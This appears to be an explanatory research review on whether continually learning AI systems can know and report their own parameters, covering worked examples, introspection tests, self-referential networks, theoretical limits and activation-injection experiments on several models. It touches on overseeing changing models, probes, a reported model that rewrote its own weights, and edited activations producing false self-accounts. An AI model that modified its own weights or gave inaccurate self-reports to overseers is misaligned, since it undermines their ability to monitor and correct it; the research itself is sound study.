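# Introspective access to one's own parameters in AI systems that keep learning

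## What it means for a learning system to know its own parameters

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are the model's parameters, or weights, and large models have many billions of them. Training a model means adjusting its weights. Developers normally stop training a model before they release it, so users get the same weights that testers examined. Continual learning is learning that goes on after release. When it works by changing the weights, the model people use on Friday is slightly different from the one they used on Monday.

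Anyone who uses or supervises a system that keeps learning has reason to ask what its parameters hold now and how the latest round of learning changed them. The answer could come from the model itself, a second model trained to describe weight changes, or a person with the weight files and the tools to inspect them. Any of these answers can be wrong when it is given, and an accurate one can go stale when the model changes.

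### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row produces one output. Given the input (1, 2), the top row gives 2·1 + 0·2 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1·1 + 1·2 = 3. These results are activations, temporary numbers that exist only while the network processes this input. The four entries of W are the parameters, which are the same for every input. A real model stacks many such layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

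Now suppose the right answer was (2, 1), so that the second output is too high by 2. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, works out for every weight how fast the error would grow if that weight grew, then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. If the error measure is half the squared difference, the gradient is just each output's error times each input. With a step size of 0.1:

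$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \cdot 1 & 0 \cdot 2 \\ 2 \cdot 1 & 2 \cdot 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second output for (1, 2) is now 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, halfway to the target. The difference ΔW is the weight update, and a saved copy of the old W is a checkpoint.

Training on one input has changed the outputs for other inputs. For (3, 0), which was not used in the training, the second output has fallen from 3 to 2.4. For (2, −1), the second output has stayed at 1, so a tester who tried only that input would conclude that nothing had changed.

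A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) makes the same kind of change without overwriting anything. It leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, in this case a column B and a row A:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \Delta W$$

With the adapter attached, the network computes with W + BA, which equals W′. Removing the adapter restores the old network exactly. In a 2×2 network, the adapter holds as many numbers as the full matrix. But a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A (rank 8) needs only 65,536, or 0.4 percent of that. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a plain-language article from January 2026, compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into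 a motorcycle repair manual. Different adapters can also produce the same update. A column (0, −0.4) and a row (0.5, 1) multiply to the same ΔW, so two adapter files can hold different numbers and produce the same network.

### Learning with and without new parameters

Much continual learning leaves a system's parameters unchanged. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where they keep what they learn after release. A CL1 system keeps it in the context window, the text available to the model during a session, and loses it when the session ends, as in any long chat. A CL2 system also writes to an outside store, such as a file of notes, which it can consult in later sessions. Only a CL3 system changes its parameters in response to what happens in use. One system can combine several levels, and a "frozen" system has none of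 them.

In the paper's notation, $z_{s,t}$ is the system's whole internal state after turn t of session s, including past messages, memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. At all three CL levels, z changes, and the answers can change with it. Because z includes more than the weights, a changed answer is weak evidence that the weights changed. For example, if an assistant greets a user by name this week but didn't last week, it has most likely looked up a note.

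Pacchiardi and colleagues use "parameters" a little more broadly than most, including the connections between component models. The weights are harder to report on than these connections, which a person can at least read from a diagram. They also exclude one-off fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) and new version releases, because neither is continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. This makes the evidence on self-knowledge awkward to apply, because in most of the experiments researchers fine-tune a known model once and then question it. That amounts to a single step of a CL3 system, under good conditions. A system in use takes many steps, each starting where the last one ended, and copies that learn separately for different users diverge.

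### What released models do

At the end of 2026, most released models still learn only at CL1 and CL2. According to Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework*, deployed language models "remain largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a context-management problem. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer explained, and what Claude seems to remember about a user comes from a separate database.

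That stored memory has become fairly elaborate. ChatGPT's saved memories at first depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar feature for agents, which reads a memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganized copy and leaves the original intact. Despite the name, both are CL2. Changes at this level also leave a readable record. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memories are files with an audit log, and a developer can trace what an agent learned to a particular session and roll it back. An engineer can also log and roll back checkpoints, but the record would be several billion numbers such as −0.2 and −0.4.

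Google's researchers use "dreaming" for something quite different. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that in their method, the model periodically stops taking input and moves recent information into new low-rank parameters. It then generates synthetic examples and fine-tunes on the ones that pass a filter. Their method is CL3, though in late 2026 it was a research method, not a product feature.

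A few companies retrain their models on data from use. The clearest case is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. (The post is undated but was in circulation by March 2026, and Cursor may have changed its practice since.) In November 2026, UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reported that Harvey and Rogo, which build AI for lawyers and financial analysts, use the startup Trajectory's platform to retrain open models. Noeri, a lab that launched the same month, changes the instructions and tools around a model and,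 "where it pays off", the model's parameters, with a person approving each change.

Composer's parameters change only when Cursor releases a new checkpoint. Every user of a given release gets the same checkpoint, and Cursor has copies from before and after each change. This makes Composer much easier to oversee than a model whose weights drift separately for each user, although a description of the model may stay accurate for only five hours.

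### Four things a report can describe

Someone who asks what is in a model's parameters may mean any of four things. The small network has an example of each just after its update.

| A report about | Example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| the numbers themselves | "The lower-right weight is 0.6." | any update to that weight |
| what they make the model do | "Given (3, 0), the second output is 2.4." | an update that affects that input |
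| what changed since a checkpoint | "The bottom row fell by 0.2 and 0.4." | the next update, unless the report names both versions |
| the activations of the moment | "The second output is 2 right now." | the next input |

These are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish another. An engineer can print every weight without knowing what the model will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the state z has too many dimensions, that these do not correspond between systems, and that most of them match no recognizable feature of behavior. They prefer to describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests), much as psychologists describe people by traits. But a trait description omits single items of knowledge, such as a password that the model has memorized. The answer to "What did it learn last night?"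 might be either a change in traits or a single item of knowledge.

Reporting a change requires some trace of the earlier state, such as a checkpoint, a log, or something that training left in the model along with the change. The bottom row of W′ is 0.8 and 0.6, but those numbers don't show that they used to be 1 and 1, because a different starting point and different training could have produced the same values. So a model could describe its current behavior correctly and still be unable to tell that it behaved differently yesterday.

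Activations are a poor guide to weights for a similar reason. When the input is (1, 2) and the second output is 2, the bottom row could be (0.8, 0.6), (2, 0), or any of infinitely many other pairs. Yet a running model has only its activations to work with, because its weights shape every step of the computation but are not part of its input. An experiment in which a model detects something odd about its activations is therefore far from showing that the model can report on its parameters.

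The three observers have different information to work with. The model always computes with its current weights, which is an advantage when those weights keep changing, but it cannot read them as numbers and usually has no copy of its earlier weights. A weight reader, which is a model or adapter trained to describe weight updates in words, takes the change itself as input, and its skill depends on the updates it was trained on. An overseer with the files can subtract one checkpoint from another to get the exact change. The overseer can also run both versions on any test, or apply a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as harmful intent, from the activations. But the overseer does not know what the numbers mean. Even a specialist would struggle to tell from raw weights what a model had learned to do, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's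 brains*, an article from November 2026.

These roles can overlap. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, worked out from another model's weights that the other model had learned to play the video game Pong. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that received its own weight files as data, which put it in the position of overseeing itself.

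### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is a self-report that is accurate because it draws on the model's own internal state. Suppose a company retrains its support assistant overnight on a batch of brusque chats, and in the morning the assistant correctly reports that it has become curt. The report would not be introspective if the assistant based it on a note in its instructions, its own replies earlier in the conversation, or general knowledge of what brusque examples do to a model.

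Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turn this into a test by exclusion. A model M1 has access to a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 reports F correctly when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

M2 may be fine-tuned on the data or have it in context. Condition 1 alone requires only accuracy, so many reports meet it. A model's report that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 meets it, but nearly every other model can correctly report the same. GPT-4o's statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" also meets it, but the statement probably comes from the training data or the prompt. The paper's most useful example is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". This report might be introspective if the model's training included no corrections of its multiplication, but if it included many, another model could infer the same thing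 from those corrections.

Condition 2 tests for privileged access, meaning that M1 can describe itself better than another system can with the same outside information. Similarly, when Alice sits in class thinking about her sick grandmother, she has access to that thought that nobody else in the room has. Binder and colleagues tested language models for this advantage by asking about hypothetical behavior, such as whether M1's reply to some prompt would be an odd or an even number, because anyone can check the answer by running M1 on the prompt. They found the advantage on simple tasks.

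The definition does not specify a mechanism. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which M1 internally computes the reply it would give and then the property in question, without writing the reply out. A skeptic can object that this is just a two-step question, no more introspective than naming the third letter of France's capital without first writing "Paris". The objection seems fair against grand readings of "introspection", but M1 still has an advantage over M2, which has to predict a computation that M1 can simply run. A more practical limit is that self-simulation would reveal what the weights make the model do but not their values, and it would reveal a change only if the model could simulate its earlier version too.

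M2 also receives M1's training data but not M1's weights. M1's report would still count as introspection if a weight reader or an overseer with the files could report the same fact. Anyone deciding which of the three to ask should therefore compare their accuracy as well as check whether the model passes the test. M1 can pass even if the fact could in principle be derived without access to its weights, since a person with the data, the starting weights and the exact training recipe could rerun the training and recreate M1. The test depends on whether M2 actually reports F, so the result depends partly on how good M2 is. In their experiments, Binder and colleagues gave M2 examples of M1's behavior instead of the full training data, and assumed that the two were roughly equivalent for this purpose.

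Continued learning complicates both conditions. The model's training data includes everything it has learned from since release (billions of tokens per cycle in Composer's case), and a fair M2 would need all of it, up to the same hour. The fact F also needs a date, because it can stop being true. The support assistant's description of itself as patient and chatty was correct one day but fails condition 1 if repeated the next, however good the assistant's access was when it first gave that description.

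## What theory says a system can record about itself

A model's weights are not part of its input, so no layer receives them as data during a forward pass (the computation that turns input into output). A model that reports on its weights must therefore base its report on their effects.

A network's outputs are sometimes enough to recover its weights. Given (1, 0), the updated small network outputs (2, 0.8), the left column of W′. Given (0, 1), it outputs (0, 0.6), the right column. These two outputs contain all four weights, but someone outside the network had to choose the inputs and combine the results, and the method works only for a network with one layer. In a deeper network, swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged, so even a perfect record of behavior would not show which weight is in which position.

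### How long a full account would be

Suppose a model with 14.8 billion parameters of 16 bits each could read all its weights and write them down. The weights total about 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 152,000, so each token carries at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17.2 bits. The list would therefore take about 14 billion tokens, or more than four years of writing at 100 tokens a second. Writing the weights in ordinary decimal digits would take several times longer, because digits use only a small fraction of the vocabulary.

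If the weights changed every five hours, as Composer's do, the model could list about 0.013 percent of them before the next change. Listing them all would span more than 7,000 checkpoints.

A report of a change to the weights can be much shorter than a report of the weights themselves. A weight matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has 26.2 million entries, but a rank-1 update to it, a column times a row like BA in the small network, takes only 10,240 numbers. The model could write those out in about a minute and a half, against nearly three days for the matrix. This depends on the update having low rank, which isn't guaranteed when training adjusts all the weights. Successive rank-1 updates also generally add up to a change of higher rank, and after 2,560 of them the list of columns and rows contains as many numbers as the matrix.

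All of this concerns literal listings. "I have become curt" takes a handful of tokens. And for an engineer who can rerun the training, the names of the checkpoint, the data and the recipe would do in place of a listing. (A model that gave those three names would probably be quoting a log.)

### Programs that contain their own description

There might seem to be a worse obstacle than length. If a system holds a complete description of itself, then the description is part of the system, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on forever. This Python program, an example that Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, borrow from programming folklore, escapes the regress in two lines:

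```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The two lines above form a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. One copy of the template is enough because it serves as both the pattern for the printout and the text that goes into the gap.

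The general result is the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Number all possible programs, and write $\varphi_n$ for the function that program n computes. The theorem states that for any computable rule f that turns program numbers into program numbers, some program e satisfies

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) has a proof that needs only three steps:

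1. For any x, let q(x) be the program that runs program x on the input x, treats the result v as a program number, and then runs program v.
2. Computing q(x) and then applying f is itself a computable procedure, so some program b carries it out.
3. Let e = q(b). Program e runs b on b, which gives f(q(b)), and that is f(e). It then runs program f(e), so the two behave identically.

Let f(n) be the program "print n". By the theorem, there is a program e that prints e, its own number, from which anyone can recover its source code. More generally, *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) states that for every behavior there is a program that can use its own source code while carrying out that behavior.

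Complete self-description therefore involves no contradiction. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code, but they note that this does not show that current language models contain such a mechanism. Their program has a working part and a description from which the whole can be regenerated. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had the same two parts, with the description on a tape. An ordinary language model has no obvious counterpart to the tape. Zhang and colleagues accept that a description need not copy every weight. After reviewing the experiments, however, they credit current models only with "quasi-introspection", and they suspect that one cause is the models' incomplete access to their own workings. They also prove that a program with access to its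 full source code still cannot decide, in general, whether a given modification would improve it.

Kleene's theorem does not guarantee that a program's description of itself stays correct when learning changes the program. If someone adds a comment to the end of the Python program's second line and runs it again, it still prints the old two lines, without the comment. The program prints a description that its author made correct, without inspecting its own code, so the edit leaves the description out of date. The proof of Kleene's theorem also gives a conversion procedure, which can be used to rebuild the program after every edit. Gradient descent includes no such step, so if the weights happen to encode a description of the network, that description will drift out of date as training changes them.

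### A network that outputs its own weights

Chang and Lipson tried to train a neural network to be a quine. The network can't output all its weights at once, because a last layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights but produces only B numbers. They therefore had it output one weight at a time. The input is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking a weight's position, and the output should be that weight. This resembles feeding (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the small network, except that this network has to be trained to give the right outputs.

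Chang and Lipson's network needed one input position for each of the 20,100 weights it had to report. Connecting those positions to 100 units takes about two million more weights, each of which would need its own input position if the network had to report it too. Chang and Lipson gave these connecting weights fixed random values and did not require the network to report them. The network therefore had to reproduce only about 1 percent of the numbers it computes with.

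They measured failure by the sum of squared differences between the true weights and the network's answers:

$$L = \sum_c \left( f_\Theta(c) - \Theta_c \right)^2$$

Here Θ stands for all the weights, $\Theta_c$ for the weight at coordinate c, and $f_\Theta(c)$ for the network's answer. The weights appear on both sides, so each training step that improves the answers also changes the right answers. Training reduced L from 90.16 to 32.10, which left a typical error of 0.040 per weight. A second method, called regeneration, worked far better. It overwrites every weight with the network's own answer for it, trains the network a little more, and repeats. After ten rounds, L fell to 0.86 and the typical error to 0.0065.

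Regeneration is an odd way to reach self-knowledge because it changes the weights to match the network's report of them. Without training between regeneration steps, it drives all the weights to zero. The network then outputs zero for every coordinate, which describes its weights perfectly, but it can do nothing else.

In a more telling experiment, Chang and Lipson trained a similar network both to report its own weights and to recognize handwritten digits. It classified 90.41 percent of test digits correctly, compared with 96.33 percent for an identical network trained only on digits. As training continued, digit recognition kept improving while the self-description got worse, until its error rose sharply. A system that must report its own parameters while it keeps learning a task is in the same position. However, the networks were tiny, and the balance between the two goals depended on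 a weighting the researchers chose, so the trade-off might be smaller in a large model with spare capacity.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such networks don't truly replicate, because outside software has to do the copying and the training. That matters for artificial life, but it seems a smaller problem for self-report, since somebody always has to ask the question. The bigger gap for self-report is the matrix that the network is exempt from reproducing.

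### Networks that write their own updates

A quine has to hold its weights in its weights. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, took a different route and let the network look them up. Every connection gets a binary address. At each time step, one group of output units emits an address, and the weight stored there arrives at a special input unit, called val, one step later. Another group of outputs emits an address to modify, and one more output, Δ, supplies the amount:

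$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\!\left(\lVert \text{ana}(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij}) \rVert^2\right) w_{ij}(t)$$

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\!\left(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t) \rVert^2\right)$$

The vectors ana and mod are the two emitted addresses, and adr($w_{ij}$) is the address of a connection. The function g is close to 1 when two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so each sum picks out a single weight. The addresses are short, since 34 binary digits would cover all 14.8 billion parameters of the model above.

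In this design, unlike in an ordinary network, the weights are input data, so a report based on val would be literally introspective. It could still be out of date. If the network reads and modifies the same connection in one step, val delivers the old value just as the new one takes effect. At one weight per step, the network would also need 14.8 billion steps to read every weight in a model of that size, and the weights would keep changing in the meantime. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment. Its training algorithm has to store a set of numbers that grows with the square of the number of connections, which would be impractical for a modern model.

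Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, a team that included Schmidhuber, made self-modification practical by giving up the addresses. In their layer, one matrix W both does the work and rewrites itself at every step:

$$y_t, k_t, q_t, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

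$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

From the input $x_t$, the matrix W produces an ordinary output y, along with a key k, a query q and a learning rate β that are used to update W. The layer then feeds the key and the query back through W. The response to the key, $\bar v$, is what the matrix currently associates with k. The update moves this association toward v, the response to the query, by an amount that β sets. The functions φ and σ only keep the numbers in a suitable range. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying a column by a row, so the change has rank 1, like ΔW in the small network.

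The layer's changes to its own weights improved its performance. When Irie and colleagues switched the stream of images from handwritten characters to photographs without warning, the layer classified 53.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4 percent for a similar layer whose update-writing weights stay fixed. On unseen levels of a set of video games, it scored 20.0, while a version with self-modification switched off scored 15.3. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later applied the same kind of layer to continual learning.

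A network that generates its own weight change comes close to having the means to report it in one respect. For a moment, its activations contain a complete and compact specification of the change, which an ordinary model under gradient descent never has during a forward pass. But only y leaves the layer. The key, the query and the learning rate are used in the update and then discarded, so the change affects later layers only through the layer's later outputs, as any other weight would. Training also rewards the network only for how well it classifies or plays, not for describing what it did.

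An engineer could route the missing quantities to the output or save them to a log, but the data would still need interpreting. Irie and colleagues found that the learning rates in their game-playing network all stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, but could not interpret them further. They had the exact numbers and the source code, which is more than any model has about itself. So a system can generate a change without being able to report it, and I expect putting the change into words to be the harder part.

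Google's work on continual learning extends the first half only. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, replace the single matrix with five small networks, which they call memories. One stores content, and the others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and a retention factor that controls how fast old content fades. Each memory generates its own training target and updates itself as text comes in. In the simplest version, where a memory M is a matrix and $\hat v$ is its target, the update is

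$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t \left(M_{t-1} k_t - \hat v_t\right) k_t^{\top}$$

where α is the retention factor, η the learning rate and I the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Someone who has the old memory needs only two vectors and two numbers to work out the new one. Someone who subtracts the old memory from the new one gets a far bulkier object, because a retention factor below 1 shrinks every entry, and the difference then usually has full rank. A log of what the system did to itself can therefore be much shorter than a comparison of checkpoints.

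Hope, Behrouz and colleagues' complete architecture, passes only what the content memory returns to a chain of further blocks. These blocks update at different rates, so a description of a slow block would stay accurate for longer. Behrouz and colleagues evaluated Hope on tasks such as translation and recall from long texts. The design adds no channel for self-report, and it gives a report more to cover. *VisionHOPE* (2026), an adaptation for images, explains that the stored content and the learning rule evolve together. An accurate account of what the system holds now may therefore be a poor guide to how it will change.

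### Measuring a system from inside

The designs so far run into limits of size and engineering. Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, argued for a limit of principle. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, concludes that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. He intends this for classical and quantum systems alike, whether or not chance plays a part. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, restates the setup, and for a classical system the argument comes down to four premises:

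1. The observer is one part of the system it is trying to measure.
2. Whatever the observer finds out, it records in its own state.
3. At least two states of the whole system leave the observer's part in the same state.
4. A full measurement has to tell apart every state that the whole system could be in at present.

By premise 2, two states of the whole produce the same record if they leave the observer in the same state. By premise 3, such a pair exists, so the measurement that premise 4 describes is impossible. For example, if the whole is three light switches and the observer is two of them, the whole has eight possible states and the observer has only four, so some of the eight must leave the observer in the same state.

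Kleene's theorem is compatible with Breuer's result. A quine gets its source code right because its author built it to reproduce that particular code, whereas Breuer's observer has to identify the system's state correctly whichever state it is in. A model whose weights keep changing needs the second ability.

All four premises hold for a running language model with no outside help if its answer is treated as the record. A 100-token answer has at most about 2^1,721 possible forms, while the weights of the 14.8-billion-parameter model have about 2^(2.4 × 10¹¹) possible settings, so vast numbers of settings must share an answer. The result is solid, but it rules out only complete reports. A model could still correctly report whether its latest update made its replies shorter, which takes a single bit, without contradicting Breuer's argument.

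An external copy of the model's weights would be a file of about 30 gigabytes. If the question is only what the weights are, premise 1 fails because the file is not part of the weights. Premise 3 also fails, because different weights would give different files. The complete record that Breuer rules out inside the system can therefore exist outside it. Premise 2 still restricts the model, because to use the file it has to bring the contents into its own activations, where only a small part fits at a time. Reading the whole file as text would take about as many tokens as writing it.

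Premise 4 depends on the word "present". A copy of Composer's weights remains exact until the next release. A layer like the one Irie and colleagues built changes with each input, so a copy of it is out of date one step later unless the system saves every update as it happens. Breuer's limit also applies in full again if the question covers the file and the machinery that reads it as well as the weights, because the file cannot hold all of that and its own contents too.

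Another kind of limit applies even to a system that has a copy of itself. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to show that an observer cannot perfectly observe some of its own yes-or-no properties, because its answer is itself one of its properties. A simple example is the question "Will you answer no to this question?" A model is wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no". More memory or a better view of its weights would not help it, though an outsider could run a copy of the model and correctly predict which wrong answer it will give. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives related impossibility results for any device that is part of the physical system it reasons about.

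What a system says about a finished update rarely affects whether the statement is true. For example, whether last night's training made a model curt does not depend on what the model says this morning. But if a system's reports about itself go into its next round of training data, its prediction of the next update helps determine that update, so predicting it correctly is a fixed-point problem.

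## Experiments that alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices

Researchers can grade a model's account of its internal state only if they know what that state was, so they cause the state themselves. They change the model's activations by a known amount while it reads a fixed text, then ask the model whether anything happened.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to nine of Anthropic's Claude models. A test with the concept "bread" takes six steps:

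1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record the activations at one layer just before the reply begins.
2. Record them for many other words too, and subtract their average. What remains, v, is a vector for bread.
3. Start a new conversation and explain that a researcher may inject thoughts into the model's activations.
4. Change the activations h at that layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
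5. Ask, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
6. Repeat the conversation without step 4, and count how often the model claims to detect something anyway.

A second model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, name the injected concept, and report the injection before mentioning that concept. The last condition excludes cases where a model starts writing about, for example, bread and infers the injection from its own words.

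In tests with 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In many of the failures, the model simply denied noticing anything, as in this response after an injection of "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

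The results depend heavily on the explanation in step 3. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its earlier intention therefore depended on stored activations, and editing them made the account false. Those activations last only as long as the conversation, so they hold no record of how the model worked before its last weight update.

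### Ruling out a habit of saying yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, but smaller models can fail this check completely. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tried 40 combinations of layer and strength on Llama-3.1-8B. Injection raised the model's preference for "yes" by the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases had a correlation of 0.999, so there was no sign that the model detected the injection.

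Asking the model where the injection happened avoids the problem, because a general push toward "yes" does not favor any one location. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) altered the activations for one of ten sentences and asked the same Llama model which one it was. It was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also picked the more strongly altered of two sentences 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers.

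Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, where AUC is the chance that a random altered run scores higher than a random unaltered one and 0.5 is guessing. Yet a probe trained on the same activations recognized altered runs with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another, so evidence of the change was available in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence fell after an intervention and distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647.

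Ferrara's conclusion that current open models cannot introspect on this kind of event seems too broad, because larger open models do better. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma3-27B detected about 39 percent of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

Macar and colleagues traced the process inside Gemma. By default the model answers "no", and internal features that they call gates promote that answer. An injection activates some of the many thousands of "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it. Each carrier responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

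They tested this account by editing the gates. Resetting the top gates to their undisturbed values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying gate values from an injected run into an undisturbed one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1 percent of cases, even though its earlier layers carried no sign of one. A fault in the reporting mechanism can therefore cause a false report by itself.

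The same work answers the objection about yes-bias for this model. If detection depended on a single direction that favors "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. But for pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, both did 23.3 percent of the time.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division between components in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten words carried an injection, or answer "none". One group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped to select the position. Average accuracy ranged from 44 to 66 percent. But small changes to the format could make the reports unreliable. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none"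 on only 13 percent of trials without an injection.

Researchers still dispute whether these experiments show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models react to an irregularity and report it without representing it as a state of their own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on that change through an internal route and does not simply translate it into words.

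### Detecting something without knowing what

Someone supervising a learning system would want to know both that something changed and what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect injected concepts without access to their content. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

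The timing of the answers supports the argument. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on which layer received the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the later layers. They conclude that when the model names the right concept, it is mostly because the injection steers its choice of words.

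The detection results were also somewhat unreliable. At one setting that the researchers considered good, Qwen with an injected thought said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so there is still an effect, but a "yes" from this model is weak evidence that it noticed an injection.

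Two other experiments suggest that models can access some of the injected content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked about it in the next. The model rarely reported an injection until they added a document explaining how it could have access to its earlier states. The document raised its probability of answering "yes" after an injection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with false alarms at 0.8 percent. Given a list of nine concepts, the model's internal predictions identified "programming" almost every time it was injected, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have left a lasting bias toward the concept, which would favor the right item on the list without any recognition.

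The second experiment used disturbances with no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) either set random activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models picked out the disturbed sentence from a pair at least 80 percent of the time. When shown a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the highest strengths, most models reported dropout at least 66 percent of the time and noise at least 95.9 percent of the time.

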